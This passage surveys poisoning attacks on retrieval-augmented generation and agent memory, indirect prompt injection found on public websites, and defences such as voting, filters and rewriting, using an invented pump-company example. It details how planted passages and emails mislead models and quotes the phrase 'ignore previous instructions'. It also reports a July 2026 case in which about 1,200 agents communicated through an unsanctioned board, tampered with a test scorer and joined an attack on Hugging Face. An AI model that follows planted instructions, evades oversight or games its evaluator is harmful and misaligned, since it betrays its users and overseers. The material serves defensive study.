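The model reads only the k highest-scoring passages from a collection of millions. With five planted passages and k set to 5, nearly everything it read was false. The size of the collection protects the model only if some of the genuine passages outscore the planted ones.

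When Zou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved texts to 50, so that about 10% of them were poisoned, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. It also worked on an agent that searched the collections in several steps, with success rates of 52% to 72%, lower than in the main experiments.

The poison had almost no effect on questions the attacker had not targeted. Across 1,000 such questions, the retriever fetched a planted passage in 0.3% of cases, and none of the answers changed. A company that tests its assistant on ordinary questions would therefore probably not notice the attack.

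### One planted passage is often enough

Getting five passages into the top five is hard for an attacker, and five near-identical claims may attract attention. Later work reduced the number to one. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how the older attack performs with a single passage per question. Its success rate fell to between 52% and 83%, depending on the collection and the model.

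Their own attack, CorruptRAG, raised the rate to between 84% and 98% on the same four OpenAI models. The planted passage mentions the correct answer but describes it as outdated, and presents the false answer as the latest information. This makes the genuine passages beside it look old, and language models tend to favour recent information. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually find it by asking the system.

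*One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that makes a single passage look authoritative. The passage covers every element of the question, so the retriever ranks it above passages that cover only part. It also attributes the false answer to a suitable institution and gives a recent date. Averaged over six models, the attack succeeded on 78% to 87% of questions, depending on the collection. When GPT-3.5 had already discussed the subject with the user for three rounds, success fell to between 54% and 61%, perhaps because the conversation contained evidence for the right answer.

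The same study measured how much the appearance of authority contributes. The researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents, changed the answer in genuine documents to a wrong one, and mixed the altered documents with others that gave the correct answer. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer.

| Share of correct documents | GPT-3.5, plain falsehood | GPT-3.5, with authority | GPT-4o, plain falsehood | GPT-4o, with authority |
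|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.6% | 71.7% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| 67% | 14.5% | 52.1% | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| 75% | 7.6% | 47.0% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

GPT-4o resisted plain falsehoods better than GPT-3.5, but its share of wrong answers rose by 36 to 44 percentage points when the false documents cited an institution and a date. With these citations, and three correct documents for every false one, the two models were about equally easy to mislead. Both models are now old and the result may not hold for current ones, but it shows that a model's resistance to crude falsehoods is a poor guide to how well it resists careful ones.

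Defenders can use the same effect. When three-quarters of the documents were poisoned, the researchers raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 88.2% by rewriting the genuine documents as complete, self-contained accounts.

Attackers can also make one passage work for many questions. *UniC-RAG* (2025) describes an attack that groups similar questions and optimises one passage for each group. With 100 passages in a collection of millions, it targeted about 2,000 questions, or about 20 per passage, and succeeded on over 90% of them. This suits an attacker who wants to send users to a malicious website whatever they ask. The *ToxicRAG* attack (2026) uses one passage per question and is still built around the same two conditions.

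### How the settings of a retrieval system change the risk

Most of these experiments used question-answering collections in which few passages address any given question. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences on such collections and on versions expanded with many more passages that give the correct answer. The attacks did much worse on the expanded versions. Success rates of 90% are therefore most relevant to questions that few documents cover, such as what a supplier's account number is.

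Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, varied the retrieval system itself. They tested all 432 combinations of seven settings on 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, then used a regression to estimate the average effect of each setting. The table lists some of the largest effects, in percentage points.

| Change | Chance that a planted passage is in the top k | Attack success |
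|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval instead of BM25 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| Graph-based retrieval instead of BM25 | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| k of 5 instead of 2 | +9.2 | Not among the five largest effects |
| Adding a clean second database | Not among the five largest effects | −4.4 |
| Copying the poison into the second database | Not among the five largest effects | +6.2 |
| Model gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | Does not apply | +16.9 |

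Graph-based retrieval follows recorded links between documents instead of comparing each passage with the question separately. It had the lowest attack success overall, but the model also declined to answer more often. BM25 may have done worse partly because of how the attack was written. Pereira and colleagues started each false passage with a sentence containing the question, which is the easiest way to score highly with a method that counts matching words. An attacker who optimised the passage for a dense retriever might reverse that result.

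The choice of model mattered more than the choice of retriever. Llama 4 Scout more often refused to answer when the evidence looked unreliable, while gpt-oss-120b answered more often and repeated the false claim more often. The length of the passages and the overlap between them made little difference.

Retrieving more passages increased the risk here but reduced it in the experiments by Zou and colleagues, probably because the number of planted passages differed. In their experiments, five planted passages already filled the top five, so every additional passage was genuine. Here there was only one, which may not be retrieved when k is 2, so a larger k makes it more likely to reach the model. A defender who doesn't know how many passages an attacker has planted can't tell whether changing k will raise or lower the risk.

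### Falsehoods in AI search

AI search retrieves documents from the web, where anyone can publish. A false page still has to rank among the top results, and search companies have spent more than two decades fighting websites that manipulate their rankings. Shen and colleagues treat this as a defence that language models inherit from the search engine.

Google's AI Overview, which writes a summary above the ordinary search results, suggested putting glue on pizza. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to unreliable content on the web pages it had retrieved. Nobody needed to attack the system, so the case shows how readily the model repeated a bad source, but not how hard it is to plant one. A DuckDuckGo summary that falsely said Donald Trump had died of rabies is closer to an attack, since AdNews reported it as a success for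 people who were trying to poison AI systems.

In both cases, most readers would recognise the answer as absurd. A wrong phone number, or a product recommendation based on a page written by the manufacturer, would be much harder to spot. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent ridiculous answers relative to profitable ones.

### A false fact contains no instruction to remove

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts defences by where they act. Some control what enters the knowledge base, some filter the retrieved passages before the model reads them, and some limit how much any passage can influence the answer. Filtering is the closest of these to input sanitisation.

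A filter that looks for hidden instructions will miss a false statement that contains none. For example, "Norvane's account ends in 4417" and "Norvane's account ends in 9082" differ only in the number. If the second is false, a sanitiser could identify it only by checking it against the correct number, and an assistant with access to that number would not need to look it up.

Zhang and colleagues used the Natural Questions dataset to compare how well a language model detected malicious passages containing an explicit instruction with how well it detected passages containing the researchers' own false statements.

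| Planted text | Planted passages detected | Clean passages wrongly flagged | Attack success with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | 95% | 1% | 6% |
| False statement (CorruptRAG) | 10% | 20% | 92–94% |

Against this attack, the detector flagged clean passages twice as often as false ones. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the documents reduced the success rate of the explicit instructions from 78% to 63%, but the rate for the false statements stayed at 92% to 94%.

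### Filters that look for signs of an attack

Some filters look for signs of how attackers write. Perplexity filters, for example, remove text that a language model predicts poorly, on the theory that manipulated text reads unnaturally. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold low enough to catch most planted passages also removed a large share of the clean ones, because a language model had written the false statements in fluent English. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, since every planted passage was worded differently. Rephrasing the user's question before the search, so that a passage containing the original question scores lower, reduced the attack's success rate only from 91–99% to 79–93%.

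*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a filter that looks for a more specific sign of poisoning, which is close overlap between passages. Planted passages resemble one another because they focus on the target question and the attacker's chosen answer, while genuine passages usually cover a wider context. The filter removes the overlapping passages before the model reads them. It should work best against several planted passages with the same purpose. It may miss a single planted passage, which has no others to resemble, and may remove a genuine page of frequently asked questions, which can be just as narrowly focused.

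Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, detect poisoned passages using a reranker, a component that many systems use to improve the order of the first search results. A reranker processes the question and a passage together, which is slower than comparing stored vectors but more accurate. Its internal numbers, or activations, contain more information than the single relevance score it produces. Moradi and colleagues trained a detector on these activations to decide whether a set of retrieved passages contains poison and which passages are responsible. The system then replaces the suspicious passages with others, so that the model still gets the same amount of text.

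In tests on three collections, the detector recognised more than 85% of the poisoned sets and located more than 88% of the planted passages, with very few false alarms. Attack success fell by an average of 89%. The perplexity filter performed much worse. However, the detector recognises poisoned passages by how the reranker responds to them and does not check whether their claims are true. The code is public, so an attacker could test drafts on a copy of the detector and adapt them to evade it.

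A different approach compares the retrieved passages with what the model learned in training. In tests on GPT-4o reported in *One Shot Dominance*, one such defence, AstuteRAG, reduced AuthChain's success rate from 81–88% to 23–40%. This helps with questions of general knowledge, but it can't protect Norvane's account number, because the model has never seen the correct one. Companies mostly use retrieval for facts like this, which are too recent or too private to be in the training data.

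### Adding sources that give the correct answer

If planted passages succeed because few others address the question, a defender can add more passages with the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Natural Questions with one planted passage per question. The success rate of the older PoisonedRAG attack fell from 69% to 14%. CorruptRAG still succeeded on about 80% of questions, down from 95–97%, because its passage describes all contradicting ones as outdated.

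The smaller benefit that Pereira and colleagues measured, 4.4 percentage points, came from a second copy of the same database. We calculate from their regression that if an attacker poisons both copies, the two effects add up to an increase of 1.8 points over a single poisoned database, so extra copies help only if the attacker cannot poison them too.

The sources need to be independent, because one forged email can change several of the pump company's records at once, as in the supplier payment example. A record that only a clerk can change, after phoning the supplier on a known number, would be more reliable than several automatic copies.

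### Answering from each passage separately

Normally a model reads all k passages together, and one persuasive passage can change how it interprets the rest. Xiang and colleagues proposed RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately from each passage and the software then combines the answers. Each planted passage can still make one of those k answers false, but it can't affect the others. Isolation should also weaken CorruptRAG, because a passage claiming that other sources are outdated can't influence the answers the model gives from those sources alone.

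With a simple majority vote, it is possible to work out how much poison the system can withstand. Suppose that m of the k passages come from the attacker. Among the remaining k − m, let a be the number that lead to the correct answer and b the number that lead to the most common wrong one. The rest don't address the question, so the model answers "I don't know" and the software ignores them. At worst, the attacker adds all m votes to that wrong answer. The correct answer still wins if:

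> a > b + m, which means m < a − b

If every genuine passage gives the correct answer, then a = k − m and b = 0. The condition becomes k − m > m, or m < k/2. The system can withstand two planted passages out of five, or four out of ten.

This calculation counts votes after the attack. A defender who knows only the votes before it has to allow for one more effect. Each planted passage that enters the top k pushes out a genuine one, and in the worst case the lost passage had the correct answer. That gives the same rule as for the classifiers trained on separate parts of a dataset. If the original votes were A for the correct answer and B for the wrong one, the result is safe as long as:

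> m < (A − B)/2

In our own example, seven of ten retrieved passages give the correct answer, one gives a wrong answer and two give no answer. Two planted passages could at worst replace two correct ones and narrow the vote to 5–3, so the correct answer would still win. A third could tie the vote at 4–4.

Majority voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free text is harder because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues developed two ways of combining text. One extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords that appear often enough. The other works one token at a time, adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token when reading each passage. If no token has a clear lead, it uses the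 token the model would write without any documents.

The RobustRAG paper concentrates on the case of one planted passage among ten. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, about the same as an ordinary system (69%). For 38% of the questions, the answer was proven to stay correct whatever the planted passage contained. Roughly another third were answered correctly without an attack but had no such guarantee. RobustRAG cut the success rate of two actual attacks, PoisonedRAG and hidden instructions, from over 90% to about 10%. The proof also covers adaptive attacks, which sets this defence apart from the filters.

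### When the vote fails

The guarantee depends on a − b, and only indirectly on k. If only one genuine passage gives Norvane's account number, a is 1, and a single planted passage produces a tie. Two planted passages win the vote 2–1, whether k is 5 or 50. Raising k helps only if the additional passages contain the correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues checked 50 ordinary questions from Natural Questions and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. With two supporting passages, the vote survives one planted passage only if it doesn't displace either of them. In the original PoisonedRAG experiment, with five planted passages and five retrieved, the vote would be nearly unanimous for the false answer. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that even a person could not answer correctly from the retrieved passages if the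 malicious ones outnumbered the useful ones.

The vote also counts each passage separately, even when several come from the same source. A network of websites such as Pravda can publish one claim at many addresses and get a vote for each page that reaches the top results. The software could allow one vote per source, but it would need a reliable record of where each passage came from, such as a digital signature from the publisher.

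Shen and colleagues criticise RobustRAG for losing information, because an answer built from keywords or averaged probabilities can omit details that a model would get from reading whole documents. Their method, ReliabilityRAG, uses the separate answers only to choose documents. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. The first model then reads the chosen documents together and writes the final answer.

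Shen and colleagues prove that this selects exactly the genuine documents if the contradiction checker is perfect and the attacker controls fewer than half of the documents. They assume that genuine documents agree with each other and that planted ones contradict them. If the checker makes some mistakes and the attacker controls up to a fifth of the documents, they prove only that the risk of selecting a planted one shrinks rapidly as k grows. The checker they used was right about 91% of the time on an ordinary test and 70% on one designed to be difficult.

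Preferring higher-ranked documents makes sense for web search, where a high position is hard to fake. It can do harm in a company's own knowledge base, where rank may depend only on similarity to the question. In the earlier example with k set to 3, the planted sheet ranks first, the payment terms second and the genuine supplier record third. The sheet contradicts the record, but the payment terms contradict neither. Two sets therefore tie for largest, one containing the payment terms and the sheet, the other the payment terms and the record. The software breaks the tie by rank and chooses the set with the planted sheet, so the assistant prepares the payment to account 9082.

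## Hidden instructions in documents and in an agent's memory

Most of the planted passages in the retrieval experiments stated false facts. A planted document can also contain instructions for the model to follow, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first systematic account of this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They drew up a taxonomy based on principles from computer security and demonstrated attacks on applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time. They argued that attackers can affect users remotely because they only have to put text where the model will read it.

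### How text becomes an instruction

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens. Before each step, the application builds that sequence by joining texts from several sources:

> input = developer's instructions + tool descriptions + notes from memory + user's request + tool results

The developer and the user wrote some of the model's input, but strangers may have written the rest. Applications usually put markers between the parts to show the model where each came from. But the markers are tokens too, and the model treats the parts differently only because it learned to in training. It calculates each new token from the whole sequence, so a sentence in an email can influence the next tool call just as a sentence from the user can.

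Suppose a clerk at the pump company asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, and one email contains a clear request to change a supplier's record. The model has a tool for editing records. If it generates a call to that tool, the application runs the call, even though the clerk never requested the change.

Attackers can use any text that reaches the input:

- An email reaches an agent through a mail tool, which typically passes on the sender's name and the message but leaves out the technical headers that could help to verify the sender.
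- A web page can contain text positioned off the screen, or placed in comments and metadata. A human visitor doesn't see this text, but a program that extracts the page's contents may include it.
- A code repository contains documentation that a coding agent reads to learn how to install and run the software. Commands are normal in such files, so a malicious one is not conspicuous.
- A tool description explains to the model what a tool does and when to use it. Because the description is in the input before the model chooses a tool, an instruction there can work even if the agent never calls that tool.

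### How an instruction outlasts its source

Without a memory, an agent stops being affected once the planted text is no longer in its input. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe how memory changes this. They divide an agent's work into sessions, with one task in each. Let M be the contents of the memory, x the user's request and τ the full record of a session, including tool results. In session t, the agent first retrieves notes, c, and afterwards updates the memory:

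> cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)
>
> Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here ρ is the memory's search method and U is its method of writing. Planted text enters the memory through τ in one session and returns through c in a later one. At the pump company, this could happen as follows (our own example):

1. **Writing.** On 3 March, the assistant reads a forged email about Norvane's new bank account. At the end of the session, it saves what it learned.
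2. **Storage.** The memory system shortens this to a note that Norvane's account ends in 9082. The sender's address and the wording of the email are gone.
3. **Retrieval.** On 2 April, a genuine invoice arrives from Norvane. The memory search fetches the note because it concerns the same supplier.
4. **Action.** The assistant prepares a payment to account 9082.

By April, the email is no longer in the model's input, and the clerk may have deleted it. Scanning the new invoice reveals nothing, because the invoice is genuine. The assistant's records show only that it followed its own note, unless the software saved which document the note came from.

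An instruction stored as a preference can do more damage than a false fact about one supplier. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an email misleads an agent into believing its user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. The agent might leak only one invoice if it has no memory, but it might leak every later one if it saves the preference. David Kasabji of the technology company Conscia, quoted in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026), says the attack "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards".

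### Early attacks assumed access to the agent

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked agents that look up past examples before acting. They added a few records to the agents' memory. Each record paired an ordinary request containing a trigger with a harmful action. They optimised the trigger so that requests containing it had vectors close to one another and far from those of normal requests. When a user's request contained the trigger, the search therefore fetched the planted records.

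AgentPoison reports attacks on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records, with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned. The abstract gives an average success rate above 80%. The introduction gives a rate of 82% for retrieving the planted records and 63% for completing the attack from start to finish. Performance on normal requests fell by less than 1%.

This attacker must be able to write to part of the memory. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker has full access to the encoder that produces the vectors, although their triggers worked on other encoders too. The user's request must also contain the trigger, which an outsider can rarely arrange.

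A later attack, MINJA, requires no direct access to the memory. The attacker sends ordinary queries that lead the agent to save harmful records itself. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that more than 95% of the insertions and more than 70% of the attacks succeeded on three models. It adds that a January 2026 paper described the test conditions as idealised. The attacker must also be able to talk to the agent, so the method suits a shared agent better than a private assistant.

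### An attack with a single email

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with much less access, who sends one email to a personal assistant and receives no feedback. The attack, called MemGhost, succeeds only if the agent saves a false memory, doesn't reveal this in its reply to the user, and behaves differently in a later session because of that memory.

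The researchers trained a small language model to write the emails by practising on a simulated agent. The reward was roughly the quality of the saved memory multiplied by how little the reply revealed. An email that didn't change the memory earned no reward. The researchers also cut the reward to a fifth if the agent saved the text somewhere it would later have to search, instead of in a file it loads every session.

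The test used 56 false memories that were not in the training set, with one email for each. The emails arrived on a working mail server, mixed with harmless ones. In foreground mode, the user asks the agent to check the inbox. In background mode, the agent checks on a schedule and may report nothing.

| Model and mode | Memory saved | Reply revealed nothing | Later behaviour changed | All three |
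|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4, foreground | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, foreground | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, foreground | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% |

MiniMax-M2.5 was easy to poison, but its replies often revealed the attack because they included its working notes. Users have fewer chances to notice an attack when a model leaves such notes out.

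Five kinds of hand-written email, all asking the agent to save a false memory silently, never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. Testing with only these cruder attacks would have made the stronger models look safe. The trained emails presented the false memory as a routine update, and a filter built to detect injected instructions missed 92% of them.

In another test, the user asked the agent to list everything it had checked and done. The attack's full success rate against GPT-5.4 in foreground mode fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases and acted on it later in 48.2%. The request made the attack visible, but the user would still have to notice the entry and delete it.

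Some features of the experiment favour the attacker. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate memories and kept the 108 that changed the behaviour of a GPT-5.4 agent when inserted directly. They used 52 for training and 56 for the test, so the last stage of the attack was likely to work on that model. They also assumed that the email had passed any spam filter, and each agent started with a clean workspace. They did not measure whether the false memory would fade over weeks of use.

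### What happens to a planted memory over time

Yang and colleagues followed planted text through longer sequences of tasks and compared five memory systems. In the first session, their attacker changes one tool result, such as a message the agent reads, and then does nothing more. The attacker has no access to the memory or the user's requests.

The main experiment had 93 runs of 3 to 35 sessions each, covering office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. After the planted text, runs had an average of 7.6 tasks in which the agent could carry out the attacker's goal (our calculation). The last two columns of the table count a run if the agent carried out that goal at least once.

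| Memory system | Later tasks where the search fetched poison | Later tasks affected | Runs affected | Runs affected, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora (linked facts and past sessions) | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti (network of relations) | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta (memory in several layers) | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
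| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

As in the attacks on retrieval, the share of tasks affected is the chance that the search fetches the poison multiplied by the chance that the agent then acts on it. For A-MEM, this is 0.898 × 0.234, or 21%. The design of the memory strongly affects the chance of fetching the poison. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the planted text word for word, but its search returned only short statements of how things were related, which omitted the instruction. The optimised text, which another model rewrote over several rounds of testing, mostly raised the chance that the agent acted on the poison once it was fetched. With Letta, this rose from 24% to 64%.

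A test that stops after the first session can miss much of the danger. With optimised text and Mem0, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 9.7% of the sessions where it first read the text, but in 21.0% of later tasks. With Graphiti, the rate rose from 4.3% to 9.3%.

When an agent acts on a planted note, the memory system may also save a record of that action, which becomes a second note with the same instruction. With A-MEM and the optimised text, 63% of the tasks in which the search fetched poison included at least one such copy. Deleting the original note would not have removed these copies. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes can also make an instruction look like an established rule.

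A full memory offered some protection. In a separate experiment, the researchers first loaded about 48 harmless past conversations into the memory, then ran mixed tasks from all four fields. The attack affected 45% of runs with Memora, 31% with A-MEM, 22% with Mem0 and 13% with Graphiti, but none with Letta. It affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, because the planted text competed with many other notes. An assistant that has worked for months may be harder to poison than the fresh agents in the MemGhost experiment, though that attack targeted files that the agent loads every time.

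### From one agent to another

Companies often divide work between several agents. One agent's output then becomes part of another's input, where it can act as an instruction just as an email can. At the pump company, one agent might read the mail and send a short report to a second agent that prepares payments. If the report repeats a forged email's claim that Norvane has changed banks, a filter on the second agent's input can check only the report, which comes from another of the company's agents, and not the email itself. A memory that both agents use has the same effect without any direct message.

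An incident in July 2026 suggests how far agents can influence one another. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack grew out of joint projects to fool or tamper with the test's automatic scorer.

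By our calculation, about 58% of the agents on the board therefore took part. This shows that text from other agents can draw many agents into an action their developer had not authorised. The figure is not a success rate for prompt injection, because no outsider planted the messages and the agents were all working on the same test.

### Attempts found on public websites

Google searched Common Crawl for phrases typical of prompt injection. Its Gemini model then judged whether each suspicious text was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. Most of the matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection. The real cases included prank instructions for AI assistants to change their tone, requests to recommend a particular business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and many looked like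 experiments.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so this could be a rise from a very small base. The search could miss unusual wording. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private email, which is the route MemGhost uses.

Forcepoint, a security company, found the same templates for hidden instructions on several websites. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint's researchers took this as a sign of organised tools, but neither they nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

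*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from another security company, Zscaler, describes two campaigns that sought money more directly. In the first, a website posed as the documentation for a Python code library. The attacker filled it with search terms so that coding agents would find it, then placed instructions in the page's metadata and in off-screen text. The instructions presented a $3 payment for a licence key as the way to fix a software error. Zscaler linked the site to a GitHub account whose ten repositories led to similar websites.

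Zscaler tested the site on an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, in a closed environment with no real money. Of the 26 models it tried, four made the payment: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so we can't tell how often each one fails.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text instructed AI models to rank the fake site as the main source for DeBank. No model accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. Without the real site for comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. As with poisoned retrieval, an independent source with the right answer made a large difference.

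### The July 2026 demonstrations

In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four attacks on AI agents published within about ten days in July 2026. One was MemGhost, and the others involved forged clicks in a browser assistant, a cheap backdoor, and changes to tool descriptions and to the connectors that link a model to other services. Researchers developed all four, and only some relied on hidden text.

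The browser assistant was Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model work with the user's web pages. It has nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, which start when the user clicks. The security company Manifold found that the extension did not check whether a person had made the click, so another extension could forge one with six lines of code. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attack requires a malicious extension that can already run code on Claude's website. By default, the user has to approve the task, but in the "Act without asking" mode the task runs silently.

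Anthropic had already limited other extensions to a fixed set of tasks in May, after an earlier flaw. TechRadar reports that Anthropic classified a second, related finding by Manifold as informational, on the grounds that only its own systems create the setting involved. Cleaning emails and web pages would not stop the forged click, because the attacker imitates the user's command and doesn't need to hide anything in a document.

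### Confirmed losses

None of these reports traces a payment to an agent that followed hidden text. The cryptocurrency wallet in the first campaign Zscaler described had received money, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that no payment matched the amount the website demanded. Even a matching payment would not prove that an agent had paid, because the site asked human visitors for the same fee. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report does not show this.

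The closest case to a confirmed loss is what AI Agent Store (2026) calls a live incident, summarising an account by the security company Mitiga. A coding agent that was allowed to run commands automatically opened a poisoned repository, collected long-lived keys to an Amazon cloud account and sent them out, all in less than two minutes. The summary is second-hand, so it is weak evidence about who was affected and what the attacker did with the keys.

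Real losses may also go unnoticed. A Zscaler researcher told SC Media that the attackers may have kept their demands between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits of typical agents. A company that finds an unexplained $3 charge for a software licence has little reason to investigate. If the instruction came from the agent's memory, the page that planted it may no longer exist.

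## Why input sanitisation works for databases and only partly for language models

A well-written program can completely prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker hides commands in data sent to a database. Hiding instructions in a document, such as an email, is the equivalent attack on a language model. These instructions are much harder to remove, because a language model processes commands and data in the same way.

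### How a parameterised query works

Suppose the invented pump company has a program that looks up suppliers' bank accounts. A careless programmer wrote it to insert whatever name the user types into a fixed SQL command. For Norvane Castings, the program sends:

> SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'Norvane Castings'

The two apostrophes mark where the name starts and ends. If the user types O'Neill Pumps, the program sends:

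> SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'O'Neill Pumps'

The database now reads the name as ending after the letter O and tries to interpret the rest as part of the command. This name only causes an error, but an attacker can type an apostrophe followed by valid SQL, such as a condition that is true for every row, and the database will return every supplier's account number.

A parameterised query has a placeholder where the name will go:

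> SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?

The program sends this command first, and the database interprets it as an instruction to fetch the account from each row whose name equals one given value. The program then sends the name separately. Because the command's structure is already fixed, the database treats an apostrophe in the name as an ordinary character. If an attacker types SQL, the database looks for a supplier with that name and finds none. The programmer doesn't need a list of dangerous inputs, because no input can become a command.

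### The "inherently confusable deputy"

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can mislead developers. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a language model has no equivalent of the placeholder, which lets a database treat input as data and not as commands. The model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark an email as data or train the model to give it less authority, but the model's design does not enforce the distinction. David C therefore thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

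In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. A stranger can't change the pump company's supplier records, but may be able to get the company's assistant to do it by sending an email. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software but not in a language model, which is why David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to reduce the chance and impact of an attack instead. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

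This argument rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. A model with no built-in boundary might still follow very few planted instructions, so the value of each defence has to be measured.

### What fixed rules can remove

Some dangerous features of a text have a fixed form, and a program can remove them without interpreting the text:

- Unicode, the standard set of characters for computers, includes some that take up no space on the screen. A program can look these up in a list and delete them.
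- A program can load a web page in a browser and keep only what a visitor would see. This would have removed the instructions in the fake code documentation that Zscaler found.
- An email has no good reason to contain the markers that separate the parts of a model's input, so a program can delete any forged ones.
- If a tool should return an account number, a program can reject anything except eight digits, which leaves no room for an instruction.

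Even these rules have drawbacks. Persian spelling uses one of the invisible characters, and a coding agent often needs a program's comments to understand the code. Limits on type and length don't help with the body of an email, which has to accept ordinary writing.

Fixed rules also cannot identify which visible sentences are instructions to the model. "Please update our bank details" may be a supplier's genuine request to the clerk. An assistant summarising the inbox should report this request without carrying it out. To handle the sentence correctly, a filter would need information about what the user asked for and who is allowed to request what.

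### Why lists of banned phrases fail

The simplest way to look for visible instructions is to check the text against a list of banned phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C advises against relying on such a list because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways.

Well-known attack phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions, are also no longer the main danger. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated office work, Slack messages, travel bookings and bank payments while some tool results contain planted instructions. With no defence, text telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to ignore its instructions succeeded in 1.5% of 882 cases, with one attempt at each. Text posing as an important message from the user succeeded in 33.0%. The researchers suspect that developers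 have already trained recent models on the well-known phrases. A list of banned phrases would therefore mostly stop attacks that this model already resists.

An attack can also avoid sounding like a command. In one example from He and colleagues, the planted text described a company policy that required someone to collect all Slack messages after a new colleague joins and send them to an outside website for an audit. Every phrase in it could appear in a real staff handbook. Google's search of Common Crawl also showed that banned phrases often appear in harmless text.

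### Marking, classifying and rewriting

Other methods are meant to deal with the meaning of the text. Microsoft's Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. The application puts delimiters around the text, inserts a special character between the words, or encodes the whole passage. It also tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

A classifier is a separate, usually small model that developers train to recognise planted instructions. The application then blocks or removes the text the classifier flags.

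Rewriting uses another language model to produce a clean version of the text before the agent reads it. That model may paraphrase everything in a neutral tone or, as in the PromptArmor defence, delete only what it classifies as a planted instruction.

The table shows results from He and colleagues for Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, with one attempt per case.

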